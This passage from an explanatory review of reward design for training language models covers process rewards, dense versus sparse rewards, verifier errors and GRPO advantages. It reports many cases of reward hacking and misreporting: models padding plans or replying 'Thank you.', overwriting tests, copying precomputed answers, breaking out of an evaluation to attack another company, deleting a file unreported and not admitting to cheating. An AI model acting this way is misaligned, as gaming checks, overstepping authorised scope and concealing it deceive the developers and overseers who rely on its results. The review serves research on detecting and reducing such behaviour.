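| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
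| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summing the step rewards gives the planning steps a lot of credit even though the answer was wrong. Step 4 was fine but loses credit because of the mistakes after it. If the model had stopped after step 3, it would have scored 2.71, more than the 2.54 it got by continuing. Training on these numbers makes the model plan more and solve less.

Cheng and colleagues instead credit each step with the lowest score from there onwards, and give nothing to steps after the worst one. People usually rate whole answers in the same way when they use a process reward model to choose among them. In practice they multiply each score by a weight and then sum as before:

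weight of step i = exp(−scoreᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−scoreⱼ/T)

Low scores get large weights, and as T approaches zero only the worst step counts. The last column of the table uses T = 1, while the training runs used T = 0.1. Every step of the failed attempt now becomes less likely, with the largest drop at the first mistake. Padding no longer helps either, because adding steps can't raise the lowest score.

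They compared the two rules by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 competition problems and averaging its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. The model started at 39.5%. With summed scores, training collapsed at training step 25, and accuracy had fallen to about 30% by step 80. Adding rewards for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. Training on step scores alone with the minimum rule raised accuracy to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on checked final answers alone. On one of the benchmarks, it also took only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy as training on final answers.

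Combining step scores with checked answers on a tenth of the problems gave the best result, an average of 53.3% across five benchmarks. Almost all of that lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the combination scored 82.5% and the other two methods 60%. On the other four, all three methods average between 45% and 46%. With two other starting models, however, the combination led both with and without AMC23.

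The minimum form only delayed the hacking, and the policy eventually found another exploit in every run that used step scores alone. In the main run this happened at training step 270, when the process score rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the design of the process reward model, which scores each step without information about whether more steps follow, and so scores a harmless remark as a good first step. The minimum form may also favor such replies, because an attempt with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score. Checking the final answers on a tenth of the problems kept the minimum-form run stable.

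Another exploit arose when one version of the advantage calculation subtracted an average score for every step, which penalised responses with many steps. The model learned to write its whole response as a single step, leaving the process reward model with no separate steps to check.

### Partial marks for the finished work

In some recent comparisons of "dense" and "sparse" rewards, the dense rewards mostly grade the finished result more finely and don't reward intermediate steps. These comparisons therefore don't test whether intermediate rewards help. Because the dense rewards are given only at the end, an agent can't collect them twice by repeating steps, but a failed attempt can still earn some credit.

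Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, describe SandMLE, a set of 848 small artificial tasks in which an agent builds a machine-learning system. Their "milestone-based" reward gives up to 0.1 for properly marked reasoning, 0.3 for a valid submission and 0.6 in stages for beating the median, bronze, silver and gold thresholds of a competition. The sparse alternative gives up to 0.1 for marked reasoning and 0.9 for gold. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 model with each reward and tested them on 22 real competition tasks:

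| Model size | Medals before training | Medals with sparse reward | Medals with milestone reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 13.6% | 13.6% | 22.7% |
| 14 billion | 18.2% | 18.2% | 22.7% |
| 30 billion | 13.6% | 13.6% | 27.3% |

The sparse reward did not change the medal rate. At 30 billion parameters, the milestone reward doubled it from 13.6% to 27.3% and raised the share of valid submissions from 68% to 100%. But there were so few tasks that this doubling means six medals instead of three, and at 14 billion parameters the difference is a single medal. The comparison also put the sparse reward at a disadvantage, because it was given only for gold while the test counted any medal. A single reward for winning any medal might have done better.

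Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, had a larger test. Their agents used search tools to plan trips that had to satisfy a budget, the traveller's preferences and common sense. The dense reward counted the share of requirements met and added bonuses for meeting each whole group of them and for full success. The semi-sparse reward kept only the bonuses, and the sparse one paid only for full success. A staged reward moved from dense to sparse during training. The models had first learned from successful examples, and this table gives their success rates on 1,000 test trips:

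| Reward | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Sparse | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Staged | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged rewards, that larger ones do best with dense rewards, and that a sparse reward, given only for success, is not enough. The last conclusion seems too strong. The sparse reward was never the best, but it was within 3.3 points of the best at every size, and the difference between two such success rates has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of test trips alone. There is stronger evidence that the 7-billion-parameter model does better with dense rewards than with staged ones.

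The sparse reward probably did well here because success wasn't rare. If all trips were equally hard, a model that succeeds 19.7% of the time would succeed at least once in 83% of its groups of eight attempts. Even the smallest model would do so in 44%. So partial marks were less needed than in the long synthetic problems, where the model barely learned anything from final-answer rewards.

The dense reward also seemed to hurt the 7-billion-parameter model outside travel planning. The model's average score on seven question-answering benchmarks fell from 41.9% before reinforcement learning to 36.7% after it. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to overly dense rewards, which they think made the model too specialised. But density alone can't explain the results, because the sparse reward also lowered the average, to 38.7%, while the semi-sparse reward raised it to 42.9%. In the smallest model,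 the dense reward raised the average from 11.5% to 24.3%.

### Do extra rewards make hacking harder or easier?

According to Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, people typically expect dense rewards to reduce hacking because they leave the model less room for it. Yang and colleagues argue instead that sparse rewards are harder to hack, because every component added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. They report no test of this claim.

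Wong and colleagues tested the first claim by training Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a deliberate loophole, which let the model overwrite the function that ran the tests. One version of the reward required all tests to pass, and the other was proportional to the number passed. With the proportional reward, hacking became dominant slightly later, but the delay was not statistically significant. By the end of training, the two rewards led to almost the same amount of hacking, and real performance was only slightly better with the proportional reward.

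As one would expect, partial marks did not close the loophole, because overwriting the tests earned full marks under either reward. They did raise the average score of honest attempts, which reduced the first hacks' advantage and probably explains the small delay. Two runs with proportional rewards also ended up producing uselessly long responses, one of them in a version without the loophole.

The step-score experiments support Yang and colleagues up to a point. A check of the final answer would have given no reward for endless planning or "Thank you.", so the process reward model did create new exploits. However, the stable minimum-form run had one more reward component than the run that failed at step 270. The extra component, the check on final answers, made the hacking less severe. The number of components is therefore a poor guide to how severe hacking will be. It matters more whether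 a new component rewards behaviour that the others would not, or withholds reward from an exploit that they already reward.

An extra reward component can also consist only of penalties. Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HIPIF*, trained agents to do household tasks in a text simulation by setting themselves subgoals. Success earned 10, and a step lost 0.1 for certain clear errors, such as naming a subgoal with no object or place from the surroundings, or getting the same result from the same action for the third time. The success rate was 96.1% with these penalties and 90.3% without them for a 3-billion-parameter model, and 99.2% with them and 91.4% without them for a 7-billion-parameter one. An agent can't gain reward by repeating a step that is only ever penalised, which fits the researchers' aim of reducing the risk of hacking, but they report success rates and not how often agents gamed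 the rules. Even a small penalty can have a large influence, because their training method divides differences in score by the spread within the group. When every attempt succeeds, a penalty of 0.1 is therefore enough to decide which steps the model learns to repeat.

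## Is a checked final result a genuine reward?

In the step-score experiments, the minimum rule stayed stable only when combined with a check on some of the final answers. But checking the final result doesn't by itself make a reward safe. Hasegawa-Johnson's lecture slides *Reward Hacking* give the example of an agent that had to stack a red brick on a blue one. The programmers rewarded the height of the red brick's bottom face, and the agent learned to flip the brick upside down. The reward accurately measured the final state, but the red brick wasn't on the blue one.

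### Passing without succeeding

One can test how genuine a reward is by asking whether a response can pass the check without being what the designers want. In RLVR the reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and an *accepted error* is a response that passes the verifier but fails the intended task. Counting everything as a share of all responses,

true success rate = pass rate − accepted errors + rejected successes

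If the checker cannot accept a wrong result, the true success rate is at least as high as the pass rate. A policy that passes 80% of the time then succeeds at least 80% of the time, however long it has trained. The learned rewards in the gold-model experiments gave no such lower bound, since the proxy score could rise without limit while the gold score fell.

Even with this floor, training can lower the true success rate. Suppose a verifier rejects correct answers written as fractions but accepts them as decimals. A policy that is always right but writes fractions has a pass rate of 0%. If it switches to decimals and makes rounding mistakes half the time, its pass rate rises to 50% while its true success rate falls from 100% to 50%. However, rejecting correct answers can't give a failing policy a high pass rate.

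### Wins, proofs, answers, tests and judges

Winning at Go comes close to a perfectly genuine reward, because the rules define a win and a player wants nothing beyond it. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, maximised its chance of winning rather than its margin of victory. Most observers thought its move 167 in the second game was a mistake. According to Hasegawa-Johnson, later analysis suggested that the move made a win by a very small margin much more likely, and the Go professional An Younggil suggested reading such slack-looking moves as "a declaration of victory".

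The margin would have been a proxy for winning. Suppose one move leads to a one-point win 95% of the time and a one-point loss otherwise, while another leads to a 20-point win 60% of the time and a 10-point loss otherwise. The average margins are 0.9 and 8 points, so a program trained to maximize the margin would pick the second move, even though it loses far more often.

Chess has equally clear rules, but a training program can only reward the win that the computer records. In the chess experiment mentioned earlier, Palisade Research set the models against Stockfish, a much stronger engine. As Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. A reward based on the recorded result can therefore be genuine for an agent like AlphaGo,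 which could only choose moves, and exploitable for one that can edit files and so change the record.

A computer-checked proof is harder to fake. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so a pass means that the formal statement is true, barring a bug in the checker. But the formal statement may still differ from what the mathematician meant. If the intended theorem concerns all functions with properties A and B, someone might translate B wrongly, so that no function has both. The formal statement is then true only because no function meets its conditions, and its proof may take one line. Conventions can cause similar errors. Lean's standard library defines division by zero as zero, so one can prove that some number has a reciprocal of 0. Someone who understands the subject can catch such errors by reading the statement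 and its definitions, without reading the proof.

Whether checking a known numerical answer gives a genuine reward depends largely on why the designers want the answer. A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4. That is fine if the designers only need the number. If they want the model to learn reasoning that works on the next problem, the check has accepted an error, and training reinforces the crossing-out. The number of possible answers also matters, because guessing passes half of all yes-or-no questions but only about one in a thousand questions whose answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999.

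An agent can also get the right answer by copying it instead of working it out. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes an episode in which o3 had to search a large log for certain entries. It found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions hadn't mentioned, and copied the answers from there. The grader marked the result correct because the answers were right. The shortcut was visible only in a separate record of what the agent had read.

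An agent can pass unit tests by writing a program that stores the expected outputs, or by editing the tests if it has access to them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a benchmark of programming problems where both are easy. A model acting as judge detected clear-cut hacks very well, and running the programs on additional hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

Rogero cites a case where an agent's code works and passes the tests, but the agent may not have done the job being tested. The software company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successes the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A company that wants its software repaired may be happy with this, but for a developer who is training or measuring the ability to repair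 software, most of those passes are errors that the tests accepted.

A model used as a judge is the least genuine of these checks because it is a learned proxy. It can accept a response for its wording, length or confident tone, as the rubric verifiers did when they credited points that an answer only implied. But judges are hard to avoid when the result is a piece of writing.

### How verifiers fail in training

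A response that fools a verifier once does little damage by itself, but training reinforces it.

Helff and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with RLVR, when asked to infer a general rule from labelled examples, listed the labels instead. Suppose that ten numbered shapes belong in box A or box B, and that the rule is "red shapes go in A". The answer "shapes 1, 4, 7 and 9 go in A" sorts those ten shapes just as well. A verifier that applies the answer only to those ten shapes gives both answers full marks, although the list doesn't determine where an eleventh shape would go. Listing also works for any rule, so on hard problems it gets more reward than trying to find the rule. A verifier that applied the answer to new shapes would reject the list.

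*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta in which agents carry out tasks in a simulated smartphone, shows how much the design of a verifier matters. Its verifier compares each action that changes something on the phone with a solution annotated by humans. The agent can look up information freely, but it must make all the required changes, with dependent ones in the right order and any timed ones on time. The verifier requires an exact match for details such as an identification number and uses a language model only to judge flexible ones such as the text of a message.

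They tested the full verifier and a language model judging alone on 450 hand-labelled attempts. The language model had a precision of 0.53, so 47% of the attempts it passed had actually failed. The full verifier had a precision of 0.99. Together with the other published figures, these results imply that the language model passed about a third of all failed attempts, while the full verifier passed fewer than 1%.

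During training, an agent produced outputs that overwhelmed the judge used for flexible text, and the remedy was to add checks against hacking. Measuring precision on a fixed set of attempts would not have revealed this weakness in advance if no attempt in the set used the trick.

Blocking one exploit may only lead the policy to another. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried other commands to get round the block. He also describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that tested what o3 does when human instructions conflict with what it believes the grader prefers. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed. One would expect this if the reward comes from the grader and the grader's scores sometimes conflict with the instructions.

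### How often frontier models cheat

Most published rates of reward hacking come from evaluations of finished models. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, points out that these models receive no reward during the evaluation. They presumably learned to cheat when they were rewarded for something similar in training. The rates therefore don't measure how many errors were accepted during training.

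In 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, or in roughly 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder and the software around the model was different.

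o3 often seemed to know what it was doing. After it had planned one such hack, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Asking it to behave had little effect. On one task it planned to cheat in 16 of 20 attempts with the original instructions, in 16 when told not to cheat, in 14 when told not to reward hack and in 19 when told to use only methods that the designer had probably intended. With 20 attempts each, chance could easily explain these differences. METR knew of only one human tester who had cheated in a similar way, although the testers were paid for high scores.

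Thaman's benchmark gives agents realistic tasks that they can solve honestly or by taking shortcuts, such as skipping a required step or reading information meant for the grader. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek took shortcuts in 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) of cases. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, took them in only 0.6% of cases. R1-Zero went straight from that initial training to reinforcement learning, while V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples.

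This is suggestive evidence that reinforcement learning encourages cheating, but the two models differ in all of their later training. The counts are also small. Each model did 180 tasks (40 separate tasks and 35 chains of one to seven tasks), so the rates correspond to 25 exploits for R1-Zero and one for V3. Simple changes to the environment, such as removing access to the grader's files, cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without lowering the success rate. These figures imply a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

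Cheating rates were higher in cybersecurity tasks, where an agent has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 such tasks from an established benchmark and audited every attempt. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of all passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts, so the share depends heavily on the models and on how thorough the audit is.

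Kouremetis also found that instructions could help if they were strict enough. A prompt that listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Yet eight models still got some passes by cheating, and four cheated more than before.

Cheating at these rates can make a test result almost meaningless. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The result depended on how the evaluators scored the cheating:

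| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating attempts as failures may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Excluding those attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks.

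### Is cheating becoming rarer?

The newest results look much better for some developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan's front page gives the figures for the two GPT-6.2 models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the others:

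| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates among the 20 models all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. The order within that group is less certain, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The test also counts behavior other than score tampering. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

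OpenAI reports a similar improvement in its own test. In July 2026 some of its agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is authorised to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

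Other evidence doesn't show a steady decline in cheating as models become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) searched for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations and found attempts by every model it examined. Its July 2026 report, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. AISI thinks the details of training, including alignment training, matter as well as raw capability. Its figures are lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss cases.

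Rogero collects three more comparisons, whose results conflict. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for the GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a coding benchmark that Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini published in 2025, also found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for the Claude models. SpecBench, which tests agents on long coding tasks, found that more capable models cheat less.

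Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the benchmarks' tasks. ImpossibleBench uses tests that no honest solution can pass, so its pass rate is a cheating rate, and greater programming skill can only help a model cheat. When an honest solution exists, a more capable model finds it more often and has less need for a shortcut. Thaman's results fit this explanation, since models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. A low cheating rate may therefore mean that the tasks are easy for the model. This can't fully explain GPT-6 Astra's result, because OpenAI's test includes impossible tasks.

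A low rate may also mean the cheating has become harder to see. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that more serious problems would be visible too. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. AISI found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. There is no evidence that hidden cheating explains Gray Swan's results. The decline from GPT-5.6 Sol to the GPT-6 models is large and appears in tests by two organisations, although they used different tasks and only OpenAI's own test compares the two directly. On present evidence, the decline is a real improvement at particular developers, not a general effect of making models more capable.

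### How much error can a verifier have?

If no practical verifier is perfect, training has to tolerate some errors, and studies from 2026 disagree about how many. Some find that models learn nearly as well when the verifier has a double-digit error rate, while others find that systematic errors do damage that the error rate does not predict.

The mathematics of random errors favours the optimists. Suppose the verifier accepts each wrong response with probability a and rejects each correct one with probability b, regardless of what the response contains. A policy that is correct with probability p then has an average reward of

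a + (1 − a − b) × p

As long as a and b add up to less than 1, the average reward increases with p, so the policy with the highest average reward is still the one that is correct most often. With a and b both at 15%, a correct response earns 0.85 on average and a wrong one 0.15, so the errors reduce the difference from 1 to 0.7. A policy can't exploit any particular wrong response, because every wrong response earns the same low average.

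Random checking errors make training less efficient, especially on hard tasks. If the policy solves a task half the time, a check that rejects 15% of correct answers and accepts 15% of wrong ones lowers the correlation between reward and correctness from 1 to 0.7. The number of attempts needed for an equally clear signal grows with the inverse square of that correlation, so training needs about twice as many as with an error-free check. If the policy solves the task only 1% of the time, about 95% of the answers that pass are wrong. The correlation is then about 0.19, and training needs roughly 27 times as many attempts. A 15% error rate may therefore seem tolerable in experiments on moderately difficult tasks, even though it would require far more additional attempts on tasks the model rarely solves.

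Suppose the verifier's only mistake is to accept a particular trick every time. The starting policy uses the trick in one response out of a thousand and solves the task honestly in 20% of the others, so the verifier is wrong about only 0.1% of responses. But the trick always gets a reward of 1, while an honest attempt gets 0.2 on average, so training reinforces the trick. Unless the policy can learn to solve the task honestly every time, it reaches its highest possible pass rate by using the trick in every response, which gives a pass rate of 100% and a true success rate of 0.

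| Verifier | Errors on the starting policy | Policy with the highest reward | Its true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 15% | As many correct responses as possible | The highest achievable |
| One trick always accepted | 0.1% | The trick in every response | 0% |

A verifier's error rate is an average over checked responses, usually from the starting policy. It reveals little about the response that the verifier overrates most, which is the one that training pushes the policy toward. The angle between two rewards, discussed earlier, has the same problem, since a single large error among 10,000 actions barely changed it. An error rate that starts low can therefore rise during training, as the policy produces more of the wrong responses that the verifier accepts.

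Errors in the answer key fall somewhere between the two cases. They are systematic, because the verifier rewards the same wrong answer to a given problem every time. If the model never gives that answer, all its attempts fail and it learns nothing from the problem under GRPO, which only wastes computing time. If the wrong answer is a common mistake, training rewards the mistake. Errors scattered over unrelated problems may still have little in common for the model to learn, but if the answers in the key consistently leave out unit conversions, the model learns to leave them out on new problems too.

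The two groups of studies can thus both be right about the errors they examined. The finding that training tolerates 15% of rewards being flipped at random does not transfer to a judge that reliably accepts certain kinds of bad answer. Such systematic errors seem common in practice. The rubric verifiers, for example, kept making the same few kinds of mistake, and training under the weaker one concentrated on them. To decide whether a verifier is good enough, a developer therefore needs to know which wrong responses it accepts and whether a policy could learn to produce them.

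## How can training on above-average outcomes reward luck or the wrong actions?

Even if a verifier correctly labels every attempt as a success or failure, training can go wrong when it uses those labels to update the policy. An attempt may have beaten the average by chance, or it may have succeeded despite some of its steps. How such attempts affect the policy depends largely on whether training weights attempts by how far they differ from the average or keeps the better ones and copies them.

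### The policy gradient and its baseline

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces the response y, and R(y) the reward for that response. The expected reward is

J = Σ π(y) × R(y)

Training changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so the gradient is ∇J = Σ ∇π(y) × R(y). Nobody can add this up over every possible response. But ∇π(y) equals π(y) × ∇log π(y), which turns the sum into an average over responses that the policy actually writes:

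∇J = average of R(y) × ∇log π(y)

Moving the parameters in the direction ∇log π(y) makes the response y more likely. *Policy gradient* training samples some responses and moves the parameters in this direction for each one, in proportion to its reward.

Most methods replace the reward R(y) with R(y) − b, where the *baseline* b is usually an estimate of the average reward. This leaves the expected update unchanged. The subtracted term averages b × Σ ∇π(y), which is zero because the probabilities π(y) always add up to 1.

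The baseline reduces noise in the updates. Suppose two equally likely actions earn 101 and 99, and a single parameter shifts probability from the second to the first, so that ∇log π is +0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. Without a baseline, the update is +50.5 or −49.5, depending on which action the policy tries. The average is +0.5, but estimating it accurately takes many tries. With a baseline of 100, the update is +0.5 every time.

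The proof requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the response it is compared with. A group's average reward breaks this rule slightly because it includes the response's own reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that this is harmless, since using the average of the whole group instead of the average of the other responses only makes the updates a little smaller (by an eighth in a group of eight).

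"Unbiased" here means accurate on average with respect to the reward, which may be a proxy. If a hack passes the verifier, an unbiased update makes the hack more likely.

### One pass in a group of eight

Before GRPO, the usual method trained a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, replaced that network with the average reward of a group of responses to the same question. The advantage of response i is

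Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task. Seven are honest and fail, and the eighth passes by overwriting the tests. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the hack gets an advantage of 0.875/0.33, or about +2.6, and each honest failure gets about −0.4. One of the seven may have failed only because of a typo, but it gets the same −0.4 as an attempt whose code never ran. Advantages in a group add up to zero, so the push towards the hack is as strong as the seven pushes away from the honest attempts combined.

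A hack stands out less when honest attempts also pass:

| Passes out of eight | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Pass, without dividing | Failure, without dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.500 | −0.500 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |

The last two columns show Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that skips the division by the standard deviation. A lone pass then gets 1.75 times the advantage of a pass in an evenly split group, compared with 2.65 times under GRPO.

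*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that dividing by the standard deviation gives nearly decided tasks larger advantages than evenly contested ones, but this is true only of the odd one out in a group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation sets the size of the group's update. It is 0.33 when one attempt in eight passes and 0.5 when half pass, so the lopsided group changes the policy only 66% as much as the even one. Without the division, the size depends on the square of the standard deviation, and the figure falls to 44%. Dropping the division therefore reduces the effect on the policy of a lone hack and a lone honest success equally.

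*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument for giving rare passes more weight. It looks only at groups that contain both passes and failures, since the others give GRPO no training signal. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, only about 8% of its groups of eight contain a pass, and the average pass rate in those groups is about 13%. A pass then gets an average advantage of 0.87 before any division by the standard deviation, compared with 0.99 if measured against the true pass rate. The paper acknowledges that the average over all groups is still unbiased. Its remedy of giving hard tasks more weight improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. On tasks with a loophole, this could reinforce hacking, because a model's rare pass on a hard task may well come from exploiting the loophole.

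GRPO's original formula also divides each response's contribution by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response. A failed response of 4,000 tokens therefore gets only a quarter as much penalty per token as a failed response of 1,000, so training favors long wrong answers over short ones. Among right answers, it favors short ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the same division in all five open-source implementations of the older method that it checked, although that method's formula doesn't include it. When Dr. GRPO removed both divisions, the wrong answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model became much shorter. Some of the growth in response length during training was apparently due to wrong answers getting longer, though researchers had often taken it as a sign that a model was learning to reflect.

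### Copying every above-average attempt equally

A simpler method is to train the policy to imitate only the attempts that scored above average. In the group of eight above, this method would keep only the hack. With graded rewards, it can also lower the average reward, even when the reward is exactly what the designers want and there is unlimited data.

Suppose that option A gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, so its mean reward is 2. Option B gives 1.9 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, so its mean is 1.52. A policy that picks each option half the time averages 1.76, so every rewarded attempt is above average. Of every 100 attempts, 10 are rewarded attempts at A and 40 are rewarded attempts at B. Training on above-average outcomes keeps these 50, and a policy that imitates them picks B 80% of the time, even though A has the higher mean.

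| | Share of B | Average pay | Attempts that beat the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 1.76 | 50% |
| After one round | 80% | 1.62 | 68% |
| After two rounds | 94% | 1.55 | 76% |

The last column rises because the filter takes into account how often an attempt beats the average but not by how much. An attempt that earns 10 and one that earns 1.9 each become one example to copy.

The advantage measures how far each outcome is above or below average. At the start, it is +8.24 for an attempt at A that pays, +0.14 for an attempt at B that pays, and −1.76 for an attempt at either that pays nothing. Averaged over all attempts at each action, the advantage is +0.24 for A and −0.24 for B, so the policy moves towards A.

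It does so only on average. In a group with four attempts at each option, all four attempts at A earn no reward 41% of the time, and the update then almost always favours B. The policy still drifts towards A in the long run because the updates favouring A are larger, but any single batch may push it towards the wrong option.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make the worse option lead even on average. Take two such groups in which B earns a reward in three of its four attempts. In the first, A earns nothing. B leads by 1.43 per attempt and the standard deviation is 0.92, so dividing gives a lead of 1.55. In the second, A earns a reward once. A leads by 1.08, but its reward of 10 raises the standard deviation to 3.16, so dividing leaves a lead of only 0.34. Averaged over all groups of this kind, A leads by 0.48 before the division and B leads by 0.38 after it. GRPO would therefore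 move this policy towards the worse option. This can't happen on a single task with pass-or-fail rewards, where the division only changes how much weight the task gets. It is a risk with partial marks and other graded scores, when a good option earns large rewards but rarely.

### Conditioning on a high return copies luck

Some methods train a policy that takes the desired return as an input. *Decision Transformer*, a well-known example from 2021, trains a network on past attempts to predict the next action from the current situation and the return over the rest of the attempt. When the network is used, it is given a high return, and the agent takes the action it predicts.

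Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this fails when chance affects the result. In their gambling example, an agent has three actions, and the training data contain equal numbers of each. One action always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third is also a losing gamble, and never pays exactly 1. Among the attempts that earned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the gamble and won. A policy that copies them gambles a third of the time, and its average is

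2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

although a sure 1 was available. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. The selected attempts show a world in which the gamble always wins, and the policy can copy the bet but not the win.

The same thing happened in games. Paster and colleagues trained agents on recorded games of Connect Four against a strong opponent that failed to block the right-hand column 20% of the time. Half the games came from a player that dropped every piece in that column, relying on the opponent not to block it. On a scale where 1 means winning every game, agents that conditioned on the return scored 0.80 with a transformer and 0.24 with a simpler network. In the sliding puzzle 2048, where a random tile appears after every move, return-conditioned agents won 57% of the time, whether they trained on 5% of the data or all five million steps.

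To remedy this, Paster and colleagues propose sorting attempts into clusters that reflect what the agent did but carry no information about how chance events turned out. The method then replaces each attempt's return with its cluster's average, so a lucky gamble gets the same label as an unlucky one. This raised the scores to 0.99 in Connect Four and 0.81 in 2048, and the agent always took the safe action in the gambling example. The method needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its training can be sensitive to settings.

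*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent conditioned on the best recorded return copies an action with a 1% chance of a reward of 100 rather than one that always yields 10. The paper's principle is that an agent should maximise over its own actions and average over everything else.

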